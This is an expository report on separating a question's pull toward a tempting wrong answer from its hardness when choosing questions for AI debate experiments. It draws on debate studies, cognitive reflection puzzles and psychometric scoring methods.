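# Measuring how counterintuitive a question is, separately from how hard it is, in tests of AI judges

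## Why counterintuitive and hard questions need separate scores

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. In their version, the two agents take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a human decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The proposal assumes that when the debaters are equally capable, lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

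Experimenters cannot mark a judge's decision on a question that nobody can answer. As a stand-in, debate experiments use questions that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot. The debaters argue, the judge decides, and the experimenters report how often the judge was right.

The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal. Judges have to get them wrong fairly often without help, because otherwise a debate can't improve their answers. But people get questions wrong for different reasons, and a debate format that addresses one may not help with another.

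### Two questions with the same error rate

A drill and a hammer cost $220 together, and the drill costs $200 more than the hammer. What does the hammer cost? Many people immediately think of $20, but the right answer is $10. If the hammer cost $20, the drill would cost $220 and the total would be $240. This puzzle is a reworded version of the bat-and-ball problem from the cognitive reflection test, a short set of sums with tempting wrong answers.

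*The false allure of fast lures* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2020) gives multiplying 297 by 34 as an example of a problem in which no answer comes to most people's minds while they work. Someone who doesn't get the correct product, 10,098, without a calculator has probably dropped a carry or lost track of a partial sum, and such slips lead to many different numbers.

In an invented example, 100 people try both questions and 60 of them get each one wrong. On the price puzzle, 50 of the 60 write $20, while the 60 wrong answers to the multiplication include 40 different numbers, none given by more than a handful of people. Marking answers only as right or wrong would give both questions the same score. Real answers to the price puzzle also cluster. In *Cognitive Reflection Test and the Polarizing Force-Identification Questions in the FCI* (2020), the tempting answer of 10 cents made up 86% of students'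 wrong answers to the bat-and-ball version.

People who fail a counterintuitive question also seem less likely to realise it than people who fail a hard one. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* reports that people who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the puzzle, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%. Frederick's explanation is that those who got it right had presumably thought of 10 cents, rejected it, and realised that not everyone would, while the others didn't know there was anything to reject. Someone who loses track halfway through multiplying 297 by 34 is more likely to know it.

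The difference between the two questions matters in a debate. On the price puzzle, the dishonest debater defends $20, which the judge may already believe. On the multiplication, the dishonest debater has to defend something like 10,198, which the judge has no reason to favour. The honest debater can refute $20 with one line of checking, if the judge is willing to follow it. For the multiplication, the honest debater must lead the judge through the working, or find the one step in the opponent's working that fails. If judges went wrong equally often in both debates, a designer could not tell from the error rate alone whether to get judges to reconsider an answer they like, as the price puzzle requires, or to cut a long piece of work into parts small enough to check, as the multiplication requires.

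### Pull, hardness, difficulty and missing knowledge

*Difficulty* is the share of respondents who answer wrongly, whatever the cause. In the invented example it is 60% for both questions.

A *lure* is a specific wrong answer that attracts respondents more than other wrong answers do, like the $20 hammer. *Pull* is how strongly a question draws a specified group of respondents towards its lure. Pull usually makes a question harder, but a question with a strong pull can still be easy if most people feel the temptation and then resist it. The students' answer sheets in *Cognitive Reflection Test and the Polarizing Force-Identification Questions in the FCI* show signs of this, with erasure marks over the tempting wrong answer next to some of the correct ones.

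*Hardness* is the work or skill a respondent needs to reach the right answer once they are no longer tempted by the lure. The price puzzle takes little. If the hammer costs *h*, then *h* + (*h* + 200) = 220, so *h* = 10. The multiplication takes more, because a respondent has to compute several partial products and keep them in order.

A hard question need not have a long solution, though. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) contrasts puzzles like the bat and ball with "stumpers", riddles that require an insight and often leave people with no answer. Attali and Bar-Hillel mention one about a clerk in a butcher's shop who is five feet ten inches tall and wears size 13 sneakers: what does he weigh? The answer is meat. The riddle takes no calculation and doesn't draw people to any particular wrong number, yet they get stuck. In the terms above, it is hard but has little or no pull.

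*Missing knowledge* is the lack of a fact without which a respondent can only guess. For example, a person who hasn't seen a particular shop's price list can't work out what it charged for a hammer last March, no matter how long they think, how skilled they are, or how well they resist a tempting wrong answer.

A single physics problem can tempt the reader with a wrong answer, require careful reasoning after the reader rejects it, and depend on a constant the reader never learned. So it is better to give every question two scores, one for pull (how tempting the wrong answer is) and one for hardness, than to sort questions into two groups.

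The pull score also needs a label naming the group of respondents it describes. A *counterintuitive question* is one with a strong pull for a stated group, and the same question may have hardly any pull for another group. An algebra teacher may see the equation in the price puzzle before the $20 occurs to her, and someone who read the puzzle last week may remember the answer. The order of difficulty can also change from one group to another. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that paid online workers did better than students on puzzles of the bat-and-ball type but worse on ordinary mathematics problems. They attributed the reversal to the workers having seen the puzzles before.

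A debate experiment should measure how counterintuitive a question is to its judges. But experimenters choose the questions, usually after reading the answers. A judge may have no opinion on a question that astonished the experimenter, and a layperson may have a strong but wrong intuition about one that an expert finds routine.

### How OpenAI's debate team chose its questions in 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people stood in for highly capable AI systems. The field has since largely moved to using language models as debaters, but the team's 2020 report is still unusually explicit about how to choose questions.

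*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a setup with two expert debaters and a judge. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

That target replaced an earlier plan to show debate transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. In one, people would answer before seeing any information. In the other, they would answer after reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct or the incorrect answer. The first baseline could have shown which wrong answer, if any, lay people favoured at the start. But the team worried that the workers were rushing, and then found that debates failed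 even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A fixed threshold was also much quicker to measure than a statistical comparison. The change was sensible while the team was trying to repair a procedure that plainly did not work yet, but it meant that the headline measure no longer depended on what judges believed beforehand.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems on subjects from mechanics to relativity. The problems require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to decide whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts.

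When floating ice with an air bubble inside it melts, the water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the ice melts into just enough water to fill the space it took up below the waterline. But both wrong answers have an explanation that might seem right. The level might seem to fall because the bubble takes up room below the waterline until its air escapes, or to rise because the ice sinks lower as it loses air and pushes more water aside. In a debate run by Barnes and colleagues about an iceberg in a tub, a dishonest debater gave the second explanation, using "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice together with its air and sometimes the ice alone. The team found that an honest debater with a tight text limit could not reliably make the judge see the switch.

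The ice cube question is hard because a judge has to keep track of what "displacement" refers to. It may also pull judges strongly toward a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues call their favourite questions very confusing to judges, which could describe a judge who has no idea as well as one who is sure of the wrong answer.

They list six properties of an ideal debate question:

1. Smart, attentive judges often choose the wrong answer, while debaters reliably choose the right one.
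2. The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well, so that they can follow which claims in a debate are correct.
3. No simple, knock-down argument settles the matter.
4. The problem needs little formal mathematics, where the team already felt fairly confident that debate would work.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have observed the result.
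6. Anyone who understands the problem can see that exactly one answer is right.

In short, they wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't".

The list requires that attentive judges often fail, which is a requirement about difficulty. The price puzzle could meet it, and so could a long enough multiplication, but other requirements exclude both. Adding $20 and $220 is a knock-down argument against the $20 hammer, and the multiplication is nothing but formal working. Excluding them removes the purest examples of easy questions with a tempting wrong answer and hard questions without one. The conceptual problems that remain are fairly hard, and how tempting their wrong answers are is unknown. They suited the team's purpose, which was to find where debates broke down, but they make it difficult to tell whether a judge failed because the reasoning was hard to follow or because a wrong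 answer looked right from the beginning.

Being surprising was not enough to get a question onto the list. Barnes and colleagues tried one about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, the toy coil springs. Videos established what a slinky does, but nobody on the team, including the debaters, could easily find a compelling explanation of why. The team dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when an honest debater can only report that the behaviour occurs.

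The slinky question is a reason not to treat "counterintuitive" as a level of hardness. A judge who relied on intuition would presumably have answered it wrongly, and the people in the room could not have corrected the judge by reasoning, however patiently. Someone who had watched the video would have known the answer without any reasoning. Everyone else had an intuition that favoured the wrong answer, and also lacked a fact that no one could turn into an argument.

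The team had to discard other promising questions because, while building the dishonest side's case, they noticed that the questions were underspecified and that a second answer was quite reasonable. Such an answer is not a lure, since the people who choose it may be right.

### Judges who started without an opinion

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions that were almost the opposite of the slinky question. They tested reading comprehension of science fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, while the judge saw only the question, two candidate answers, the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges in debates between humans reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

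Michael and colleagues used questions that had been selected to be hard for a different group of people. Most readers given 45 seconds with the story had answered them wrongly, while all readers given unlimited time had answered correctly. For the wrong option in each debate, they used the one that the readers with unlimited time had most often marked as the best distractor. The judges had never seen the stories, which were fiction, so they had little reason to favor even a strong distractor. Before the debate, they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. The judges therefore started out without the knowledge to answer the questions, but with almost no pull toward the wrong answer.

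Michael and colleagues note in their limitations that their judges began each debate with no strong opinion on the question, and that the experiment did not test how debate holds up against strong existing views or habits such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. The 84% is therefore good evidence that two opposed experts can get missing facts across to an uninformed judge, but much weaker evidence that they can persuade a judge to give up a mistaken belief.

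Even if judgments are evenly split at the start, a judge can still be pulled toward the wrong answer later, after seeing material that can be misread. The researchers reviewed the mistaken judgments by hand and tagged each with one or more possible causes. In 29% of the mistaken debates, they recorded that the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition held by the judge. With 154 human debates and 84% accuracy, that is about seven debates, too few to support much of a conclusion. The researchers also knew the judge had been wrong when they read the transcripts, which may have influenced their tags. In some later work, including *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges stated their beliefs before the arguments began, so those beliefs can be compared with their verdicts.

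## Measuring the pull from the pattern of answers

The easiest evidence of a pull to collect is a count of how many people chose each answer. The count can come from an old exam or a short online survey, and nobody has to report how sure they felt. Combined with an assumption about how people guess, it gives an estimate of how many were misled.

### Knowing, being misled and guessing

Suppose a question has *k* options, one of them correct and one a lure. A share *K* of the respondents know the answer and choose it. A share *M* are misled and choose the lure. Everyone else guesses evenly among all the options, so each option gets an extra (1 − *K* − *M*)/*k*. Then

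P(correct) = *K* + (1 − *K* − *M*)/*k*

P(lure) = *M* + (1 − *K* − *M*)/*k*

and every other wrong option gets only the guesses.

This model is a simplification devised for this report, not an established scoring method, though physics education has a similar method. *Model Analysis* sorts students' answers about force and motion by whether they fit the expert view, a common incorrect view (that there is always a force in the direction of motion) or neither. It also notes that a student can hold the expert view and still apply it wrongly, so *K* will miss some people who understand the principle.

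Nobody observes *K* and *M* directly, but the share of people who choose the unpopular wrong options shows roughly how much guessing there is. In an invented example, two questions have four options each, and 30% of people answer each question correctly.

On question A, 50% choose the lure and 10% choose each of the other two wrong options. If only guessers choose those two, guessing adds 10 points to every option. Subtracting 10 points from the correct answer and from the lure leaves *K* = 0.20 and *M* = 0.40, and the remaining 40% are guessing.

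On question B, the wrong answers split evenly, at 23.3% each. Guessing now adds 23.3 points to every option, including the correct one, so *K* is only about 0.07. *M* is 0, and about 93% of people are guessing.

Both questions have a difficulty of 70%, but three times as many people know the answer to question A as to question B. In a debate on question A, 40% of judges would start on the dishonest debater's side, while on question B nearly all would start undecided.

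These estimates are noisy in small samples. With 100 respondents, the *M* of 0.40 has a margin of error of about 0.12. The estimates are also biased upward when experimenters take the most popular wrong answer to be the lure, as they usually do. If 70 people are equally likely to choose each of three wrong options, the most popular one will get about 27 of them on average, rather than 23, and the formulas will give an *M* of about 0.06 from chance alone. Experimenters can avoid this bias by naming the lure in advance, or by identifying it from half of the respondents and measuring its pull on the other half.

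### Why two answers are not enough

Many debate questions offer the judge only two answers. With *k* = 2, the first formula simplifies to

P(correct) = 1/2 + (*K* − *M*)/2

so the data give *K* − *M*, which is 2 × P(correct) − 1, and nothing more. There is no third option to show how many people guessed.

Suppose 40% of judges choose correctly before a debate, which makes *K* − *M* equal to −0.20. Perhaps 20% of the judges are misled, 80% are guessing and nobody knows the answer. Or perhaps 40% know the answer, 60% are misled and nobody is guessing. The score is the same in both cases, but the honest debater would have to change far more minds in the second.

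A score of 50% is also ambiguous. The judges could have no idea, or they could be split into two equal groups, each confident in a different answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges' stated probabilities were nearly all close to 50%, which ruled out two confident groups.

If an experimenter cut each question down to the correct answer and the lure, and the guessers split evenly between them, 40% of people would answer question A correctly and 53% would answer question B correctly. The questions looked equally difficult with four options but would not with two, and the experimenter could not tell from either two-option score how many people were misled.

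So a two-answer debate question needs a first round of scoring with more options, or with a blank for people to fill in. *Concentration analysis* (Bao and Redish, 2001) recommends at least five options for this kind of work. With three or fewer, it says, a question is close to true-or-false, and the score already determines most of the information the wrong answers could add. In the model above, three options are just enough to calculate *K* and *M*, and checking whether people guess evenly takes at least four.

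Accuracy below chance is one result that does reveal a pull even with two answers. The first formula rearranges to

P(correct) − 1/*k* = [(*k* − 1)*K* − *M*]/*k*

If nobody is misled, the right-hand side can't be negative, because guessing alone gives chance accuracy and anyone who knows the answer raises it. Accuracy falls below chance only when *M* is more than (*k* − 1) times *K*.

That condition is hard to meet, because with four options, misled people have to outnumber those who know the answer by more than three to one. On question A the ratio is only two to one, so accuracy is 30%, above the 25% expected from guessing, even though two people in five are misled. An experimenter who looked for counterintuitive questions only among those with below-chance scores would miss question A.

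The shortfall also has to be too large to be explained by sampling error. The experimenter should shuffle the options too, because a habit of guessing a middle option can lower accuracy when the correct answer is at the end.

### The lure share

The *lure share* is the fraction of all wrong answers that are the lure. On question A it is 50/70, or 0.71. On question B each wrong option gets a third of the wrong answers, which is the lowest share the most popular wrong answer can have with four options.

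The lure share needs no model of guessing, and it works for questions without answer options. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people eight puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and reported how many people answered correctly and how many made the most common error. The last column here is the number who made the most common error divided by the number who made any error.

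| Puzzle | Correct | Most common error | Lure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elves wrapping gifts | 36% | 59% | 0.92 |
| Price of a drill and a hammer | 26% | 67% | 0.91 |
| Weights of a dog and a cat | 40% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Green and red apples | 14% | 66% | 0.77 |
| Baby bird doubling in weight | 55% | 29% | 0.64 |
| Toaster at 20% off | 37% | 38% | 0.60 |
| Girl ranked 15th from both ends | 29% | 34% | 0.48 |
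| Shared bottle of cider | 31% | 19% | 0.28 |

The drill and hammer puzzle and the cider puzzle are almost equally difficult. In the first, a version of the price puzzle with a total of $330, 67% of respondents wrongly answered $30 and only 7% gave some other wrong answer. In the second, respondents have to work out how long a bottle of cider would last Jack and Jill together if Jack alone can drink it in 6 days and Jill alone in 12. The answer is 4 days. The most common error was 9, halfway between 6 and 12, but half of all respondents gave neither 4 nor 9.

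Because people typed in a number, someone who didn't know the answer was unlikely to guess it. *K* and *M* for the drill and hammer are therefore close to the raw figures of 0.26 and 0.67. People could have written any number, and many still wrote 9, so 0.28 is not a sign of even guessing. Lure shares from typed answers and from multiple-choice questions have different minimums, so a ranking should not mix them.

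Physics students' answers show the same contrast. Bao and Redish analysed how 778 university students answered the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice mechanics test whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Before the course, 33% answered one question about Newton's third law correctly, and 66% chose the same wrong answer. On each of two other questions, 34% answered correctly, but the answers were spread almost at random. Both questions required students to combine several pieces of physics.

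To measure how far wrong answers cluster, Bao and Redish use all of the wrong options instead of only the most popular one. If *n* wrong options receive *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ answers, and *W* is their total, the formula is

Γ = [√*n*/(√*n* − 1)] × [√(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²)/*W* − 1/√*n*]

Γ is 0 when the wrong answers split evenly and 1 when they are all the same. Question A scores 0.39 and question B scores 0. The formula doesn't use the number of correct answers, so Γ can take any value at any level of difficulty, as long as some answers are wrong.

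Whether clustering and difficulty go together in practice depends on the questions. On the Force Concept Inventory, the questions with the lowest scores before teaching had an average Γ of about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for the rest. *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers’ Subject Matter Knowledge* uses the lure share itself, under the name "misconception strength", on 29 biology questions. The share ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 and had no significant correlation with difficulty. With 29 questions, though, a correlation weaker than about 0.37 would not have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

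The biology researchers also found evidence that the lure share matters for teaching. They asked teachers to answer each question and predict their students' most common wrong answer, then tested 2,749 students at the start and end of the school year. Among students whose teachers knew the right answer, those whose teachers could also predict the wrong one did about as well as the others on questions with a low lure share. On questions with the highest lure shares, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at the end of the year. The researchers didn't assign teachers at random, and teachers who know their students' mistakes may be better in other ways. But in that case their students would probably have done better on all the questions, and the advantage appeared mainly on those with a strong lure.

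The lure share can be high even when few people chose the lure. On one of the biology questions, about the nucleus of a cell, 68% of students correctly chose that it contains DNA, and 17% chose that it is located in the centre. The listed wrong answers add up to 31%, so the lure share is 17/31, or 0.55. The researchers print 0.53 because they divided by the full 32% who did not answer correctly. More than half of the wrong answers were the same, but the model above gives an *M* of only about 0.12.

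The two measures can move in opposite directions. On another Force Concept Inventory question, 42% of students in traditional classes chose the main wrong answer before the course and 38% chose it afterwards. That answer's share of all wrong answers rose from 0.55 to 0.75, because teaching had removed most of the other errors. An experimenter running a debate should report both measures, because *M* measures how many judges start on the wrong side and the lure share measures how much of the error a debater could remove by refuting a single answer.

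Neither measure explains why people converge on an answer. Elbulok (2021), in *A Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling Approach to Diagnosing Misconceptions and Subskills*, gives the example of 26 − 17. A student who answers 8 has probably miscounted by one, while a student who answers 11 may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Elbulok would call the second error a misconception if the student repeats it on similar problems. A class could reach 11 through slow, careful work with a faulty method, even if the answer never looked obvious. Giving people several similar problems would show whether they keep using the same method, but answer counts alone can't show whether a wrong answer was tempting or just the result of a common error in method.

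### Entropy and surprisal

Researchers who work with probabilities may prefer to measure the spread of answers by its *entropy*, which is how unpredictable a randomly chosen respondent's answer is, in bits. Entropy is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all the options, where *p* is the share of respondents who chose each option. For a question with four options, it ranges from 0 bits, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2 bits, when all four options are equally popular.

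The *surprisal* of the correct answer depends on that option alone. It is log₂(1/P(correct)), so it grows as fewer people get the question right. Questions A and B are both at 30% correct, which gives each a surprisal of 1.74 bits. Surprisal is difficulty on a different scale, and can't distinguish a question with a lure from one without.

Entropy does separate them, at 1.69 bits for question A and 1.99 for question B. But it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If 50% of people chose the correct answer to question A and 30% chose the lure, the entropy would still be 1.69. Entropy is 0 both when everybody answers correctly and when everybody chooses the lure.

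Surprisal and entropy are more useful together. High surprisal with low entropy means most people are wrong and their answers cluster, while high surprisal with high entropy means they are wrong in different ways. But low entropy could come from one lure or from two that split the respondents, and the lure share is easier to explain.

### What test designers already do

Test designers call wrong options distractors and have long checked how each one performs, a practice that Haberman, Liu and Lee (2019) describe as routine in educational testing in *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*. Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020) set out the usual checks in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*. A distractor needs revising if fewer than 5% of people choose it. Those who choose it should do worse on the test as a whole. Designers also divide people into ability groups and plot how often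 each group picks each option.

The plots matter here because a lure may appeal to some ability groups more than others. The nominal response model, which Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored* (1972), introduced, describes this with two numbers for every option. For a person of ability *θ*, the probability of choosing option *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*a*ⱼ*θ* + *c*ⱼ) / Σₕ exp(*a*ₕ*θ* + *c*ₕ)

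where the sum runs over all the options. The intercept *c*ⱼ sets how popular the option is among people of average ability, for whom *θ* = 0. The slope *a*ⱼ sets how its popularity changes, relative to the other options, as ability rises.

For example, a question might have three options: the correct answer, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0; the lure, with a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.5; and another wrong answer, with a slope of −1 and an intercept of 0. Among people of very low ability (*θ* = −2), only 18% choose the lure, because most choose the other wrong answer. At average ability (*θ* = 0), 45% choose it, because these people know enough to find it tempting but not enough to reject it. At *θ* = 2, the share falls back to 18%, because most people answer correctly.

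Over the same range, the lure's share of the wrong answers rises from 0.18 to 0.62 to 0.92. Able people rarely miss this question, but when they do, they nearly always choose the lure. A lure share measured on a mixed crowd averages over groups like these, so it may not apply to a panel of more able judges.

Bock tried the model on twenty vocabulary questions. It estimated ability much more precisely than right-or-wrong marking did for people below the median, and about equally well for those above. This is as expected, since weaker respondents give more wrong answers for the model to use.

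Bock's aim was to measure people, though, and a debate experimenter wants to measure questions. Smith and Bendjilali defend ranking wrong answers with only half of the model's parameters, arguing that a test exists to estimate students' overall knowledge. Measuring pull requires both the slopes and the intercepts, because both affect how popular an option is in a given group.

Forthmann and colleagues describe a later variant, the nested logit model, that is closer to what a debate experimenter needs because it has separate parameters for difficulty and the pattern of errors. It first models whether a person solves the question, and then which wrong answer they choose if they don't. But all these models need the same people to answer many questions, and Forthmann and colleagues doubt that the nested version is usable with samples of around 200. Plain counts of the answers are the realistic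 choice for a few dozen debate questions and a modest survey.

### When people don't guess evenly

The estimates of *K* and *M* depend on guessers choosing each option equally often. The biology researchers similarly write that students without knowledge or misconceptions would choose each option about equally often. Their question about the cell nucleus casts some doubt on this. Besides the lure, 9% of students chose the option saying that the nucleus is defined by protons and neutrons, while 2% and 3% chose the other two wrong options. An average of about 440 students took each test form, so a gap that size is very unlikely to be chance. Presumably some students were thinking of the nucleus of an atom.

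A simple test for even guessing on a four-option question compares the two options other than the correct answer and the lure. If 100 people answer and those two options get 10 each, the result is consistent with even guessing. If they get 18 and 2, it isn't, because a fair split would be that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. *Application of the BS Model to a Science Test, MMLE, MULTILOG* (de Ayala, 2009) shows a more formal version for four-option questions. It fits a model with a hidden group of people who don't know the answer, once with their choices fixed at 25% per option and once without that restriction, and compares the fits.

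Passing such a test is not proof, because the test doesn't measure how guessers treat the correct answer. On a counterintuitive question, the correct answer may look absurd, and guessers may avoid it. If 10% choose the correct answer, 50% the lure and 20% each of the others, the formulas give a *K* of −0.10. A share of people can't be negative, so this result warns of a problem. If a few more people had known the answer, *K* would have been positive but still too low, with no sign of the error.

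People may also rule out some options before they guess. *The Nedelsky model for multiple choice items* (2003) assumes that respondents discard the answers they recognise as wrong and guess at random from the rest. Suppose that on question A all the guessers discard the same silly option. The correct answer then gets 33.3%, the lure 53.3%, the third option 13.3% and the silly one 0%. The formulas now give *K* = 0.27 and *M* = 0.47, although the true values are still 0.20 and 0.40. But *K* − *M* remains −0.20, because it equals P(correct) − P(lure) whenever guessers choose the correct answer and the lure equally often, whatever they do with the other options. This difference is therefore the safest number to report when the separate estimates of *K* and *M* look doubtful.

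A second lure distorts the estimates more. Take, for example, the Force Concept Inventory question whose lure share rose after teaching. Before the course, 24% of the students in traditional classes answered it correctly, 42% chose the main wrong answer, 27% chose another, and 6% and 2% chose the remaining two. The formulas allow for only one lure, so they count the 27% as guessers and give *K* = 0.12 and *M* = 0.30.

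But the two popular wrong answers rest on the same mistaken belief that there is a force in the direction of motion, and differ only in whether they include the normal force, the push of a surface on an object. If both are lures, only the 6% and the 2% reflect guessing, so *K* rises to 0.20 and the share of misled students doubles to 0.61. In a debate between the correct answer and the main lure, many students who chose the other lure would probably side with the main one, so the single-lure estimate would badly understate the opposition.

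The remedy here is to group answers by the belief behind them before looking at the counts. Each belief needs its own *M*, and at least one wrong option must attract only guessers, so a four-option question can have at most two lures. With two lures, the model fits almost any set of counts, so a good fit is not evidence that the lures are real. *A Mixture Item Response Model for Multiple-Choice Data* handles a related case, using a test of English usage as its example, by assuming hidden groups of people drawn to different wrong answers. In such a case, the lure share for the whole sample could look low even if every group had a strong lure of its own.

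Language models don't spread their mistakes evenly either. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models of various sizes with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if its mistakes were spread evenly. But the probabilities that models gave to the letters of the wrong options correlated only moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37. The correlations fell below 0.2 when the researchers instead scored the text of each answer on its own. Counts of people's answers are therefore a fair first guess at which wrong answer a model judge will pick, but they can't replace testing the model.

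## Confident wrong answers in lay surveys

Counting answers can't directly show whether people who chose a lure believed it or were guessing. A survey can help tell the two apart by asking people, immediately after they answer, how sure they are. Guessers should say they are guessing, and misled people should say they are fairly sure.

This method works with any number of options, even if guesses aren't spread evenly among them. But it assumes that people can report how strongly they believe something, and evidence from repeated surveys suggests that this is only partly true.

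### The Certainty of Response Index

Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) introduced the Certainty of Response Index to help physics teachers identify misconceptions. A student who has never encountered an idea needs ordinary teaching, but one who firmly believes something false may need a different kind of lesson.

After each multiple-choice question, students rate their certainty on a six-point scale. A rating of 0 means a total guess, and 5 means complete confidence that they know the principles and laws needed for the answer. The cut-off is 2.5, the middle of the scale, which gives four combinations:

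| | Unsure (0, 1 or 2) | Sure (3, 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Lack of knowledge, with a lucky guess | Knowledge of the correct idea |
| Wrong answer | Lack of knowledge | Misconception |

Hasan and colleagues based the wrong options on known misconceptions, so a confident choice of one points to a particular false belief.

The index provides a check on the estimates of *K* and *M*, which were 0.20 and 0.40 for the invented question A. If 20 people in 100 were sure and right, and 40 were sure and chose the lure, the two methods would agree despite their quite different assumptions.

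For a whole class, Hasan and colleagues average the certainty ratings for right and wrong answers separately, then consider both averages alongside the share who answered correctly. When that share is low, high average certainty in both groups suggests a misconception, while low average certainty in both suggests a lack of knowledge. But an average can hide a split between sure and unsure respondents. If half of the people who chose a lure rate their certainty at 5 and the other half at 0, the average is 2.5, the same as if half had chosen 3 and the other half 2. An experimenter choosing debate questions would learn more from the share of all respondents who chose the lure and were sure of it.

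### What a reason adds

A confident wrong answer can have more than one cause, so respondents in three-tier tests give an answer, then a reason for it, then a certainty rating. A respondent counts as having a misconception only if the answer and the reason are both wrong and the respondent is sure.

*New Diagnostic Test Measures Misconceptions*, a summary from the North American Association for Environmental Education, describes a test that asks for an answer, a reason for it and a certainty rating. Arslan, Cigdemoglu and Moseley gave the test to 256 trainee teachers at a university in the American Southwest. Of all the trainees, 56% wrongly linked global warming to the depletion of the ozone layer, 40% also chose a matching wrong reason, and only 18% did both and were confident.

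A survey that stopped at the first tier would probably have overstated how many trainees believed the false link. The drop doesn't prove that 18% is the true figure, though, because adding a condition can only lower the count. Some trainees may have believed the link but not recognised their own reason among the options.

In a debate experiment, a judge who confidently chooses the lure for an unusual reason still starts out agreeing with the dishonest debater, so leaving that judge out of the count would understate the lure's appeal. Judges' reasons are more useful for working out what the honest debater has to refute. They can also help identify judges who chose the correct answer through faulty reasoning and might abandon it once the debate begins.

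### Certainty ratings on a mechanics test

*Confidence versus Performance as Indicator of the Presence of Alternative Conceptions* (Potgieter, Malatje and colleagues, 2010) checked the index against students' explanations. The researchers gave 20 mechanics questions, most from the Force Concept Inventory, to 33 physics students at the University of Pretoria. The students chose an answer, explained it in writing and rated their certainty from 0 to 3. The researchers picked this group because it had performed best in a larger study of 982 students, which reduced guessing.

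The middle of the certainty scale, 1.5, did not work as a cut-off because the students were so confident in general that only one question had an average certainty for wrong answers below it. The researchers switched to the test's overall average certainty, 2.2. Three questions had below-average scores and an average certainty for wrong answers of at least 2.2.

In one of the three, a person pulls a block across a rough floor at constant speed, using a force angled upwards. Students had to compare the pull with friction, and the floor's upward push with the block's weight. Only 6% answered correctly, while 76% chose the same wrong option, a lure share of 0.81. Average certainty for wrong answers was 2.6 out of 3. The explanations showed that students chose the lure for two different reasons. About half of the class thought the pull had to exceed friction to keep the block moving, a common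 misconception. Another 24% reasoned correctly about the horizontal forces but forgot that the pull also lifts the block slightly.

The other two questions each had a score of 36%. One was about the forces on an object moving up and down, and 46% of students explained their answer with the familiar misconception that the object has an upward push that fades as it rises. The other was about a car towing a vehicle of twice its mass. Nearly half of the students forgot to include the towing car, so they doubled the mass instead of tripling it. Potgieter and colleagues count the towing question as a false alarm because the students understood the physics but made an oversight.

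For choosing debate questions, this apparent false alarm may be a correct flag. Many students reached the same wrong answer, and those who answered wrongly were almost as confident as those who answered correctly (2.2 against 2.3). A question can draw people strongly toward a wrong answer even when they hold no misconception, as in the price puzzle, where people who answer $20 don't have a false theory about hammers.

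The index also missed a question that 64% answered correctly, although a third of the students gave a misconception in their explanations. To find such cases, Potgieter and colleagues turned to a Rasch model, which assigns each student an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = exp(*θ* − *b*) / [1 + exp(*θ* − *b*)]

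A related model for rating scales estimated how readily students answered each question with confidence. The researchers rescaled difficulty to run from 0 to 100 and plotted it against confidence, which ran from −1.5 to 1.5. If students judged themselves perfectly, the questions would lie near a line falling from the top left to the bottom right:

expected confidence = 1.5 − 0.03 × difficulty

The block question had a difficulty of 88, for which the line gives a confidence of −1.15. Its actual confidence was 1.08, which is 2.23 above the line. The question about the rising and falling object was 0.60 above the line, and the towing question, with the same difficulty, was only 0.14 above. All four questions with the most widespread misconceptions were on the overconfident side of the line.

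Much of the improvement may have come from the plot rather than the Rasch model, which puts the questions in almost the same order of difficulty as the raw percentages do. The researchers now compared confidence with the level expected for a question of that difficulty, instead of using one cut-off for every question. They placed the line themselves, as a practical guide. With 33 students, each person accounts for three percentage points, so the ranking needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

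### Replacing the cut-off with hidden groups

People use certainty scales differently. One student may often give a rating of 4 while another rarely does, but a fixed cut-off treats their 4s alike. Chen, Andersson and Zhu (2022), in *A Factor Mixture Model for Item Responses and Certainty of Response Indices*, criticise such cut-offs as arbitrary and note that they ignore measurement error.

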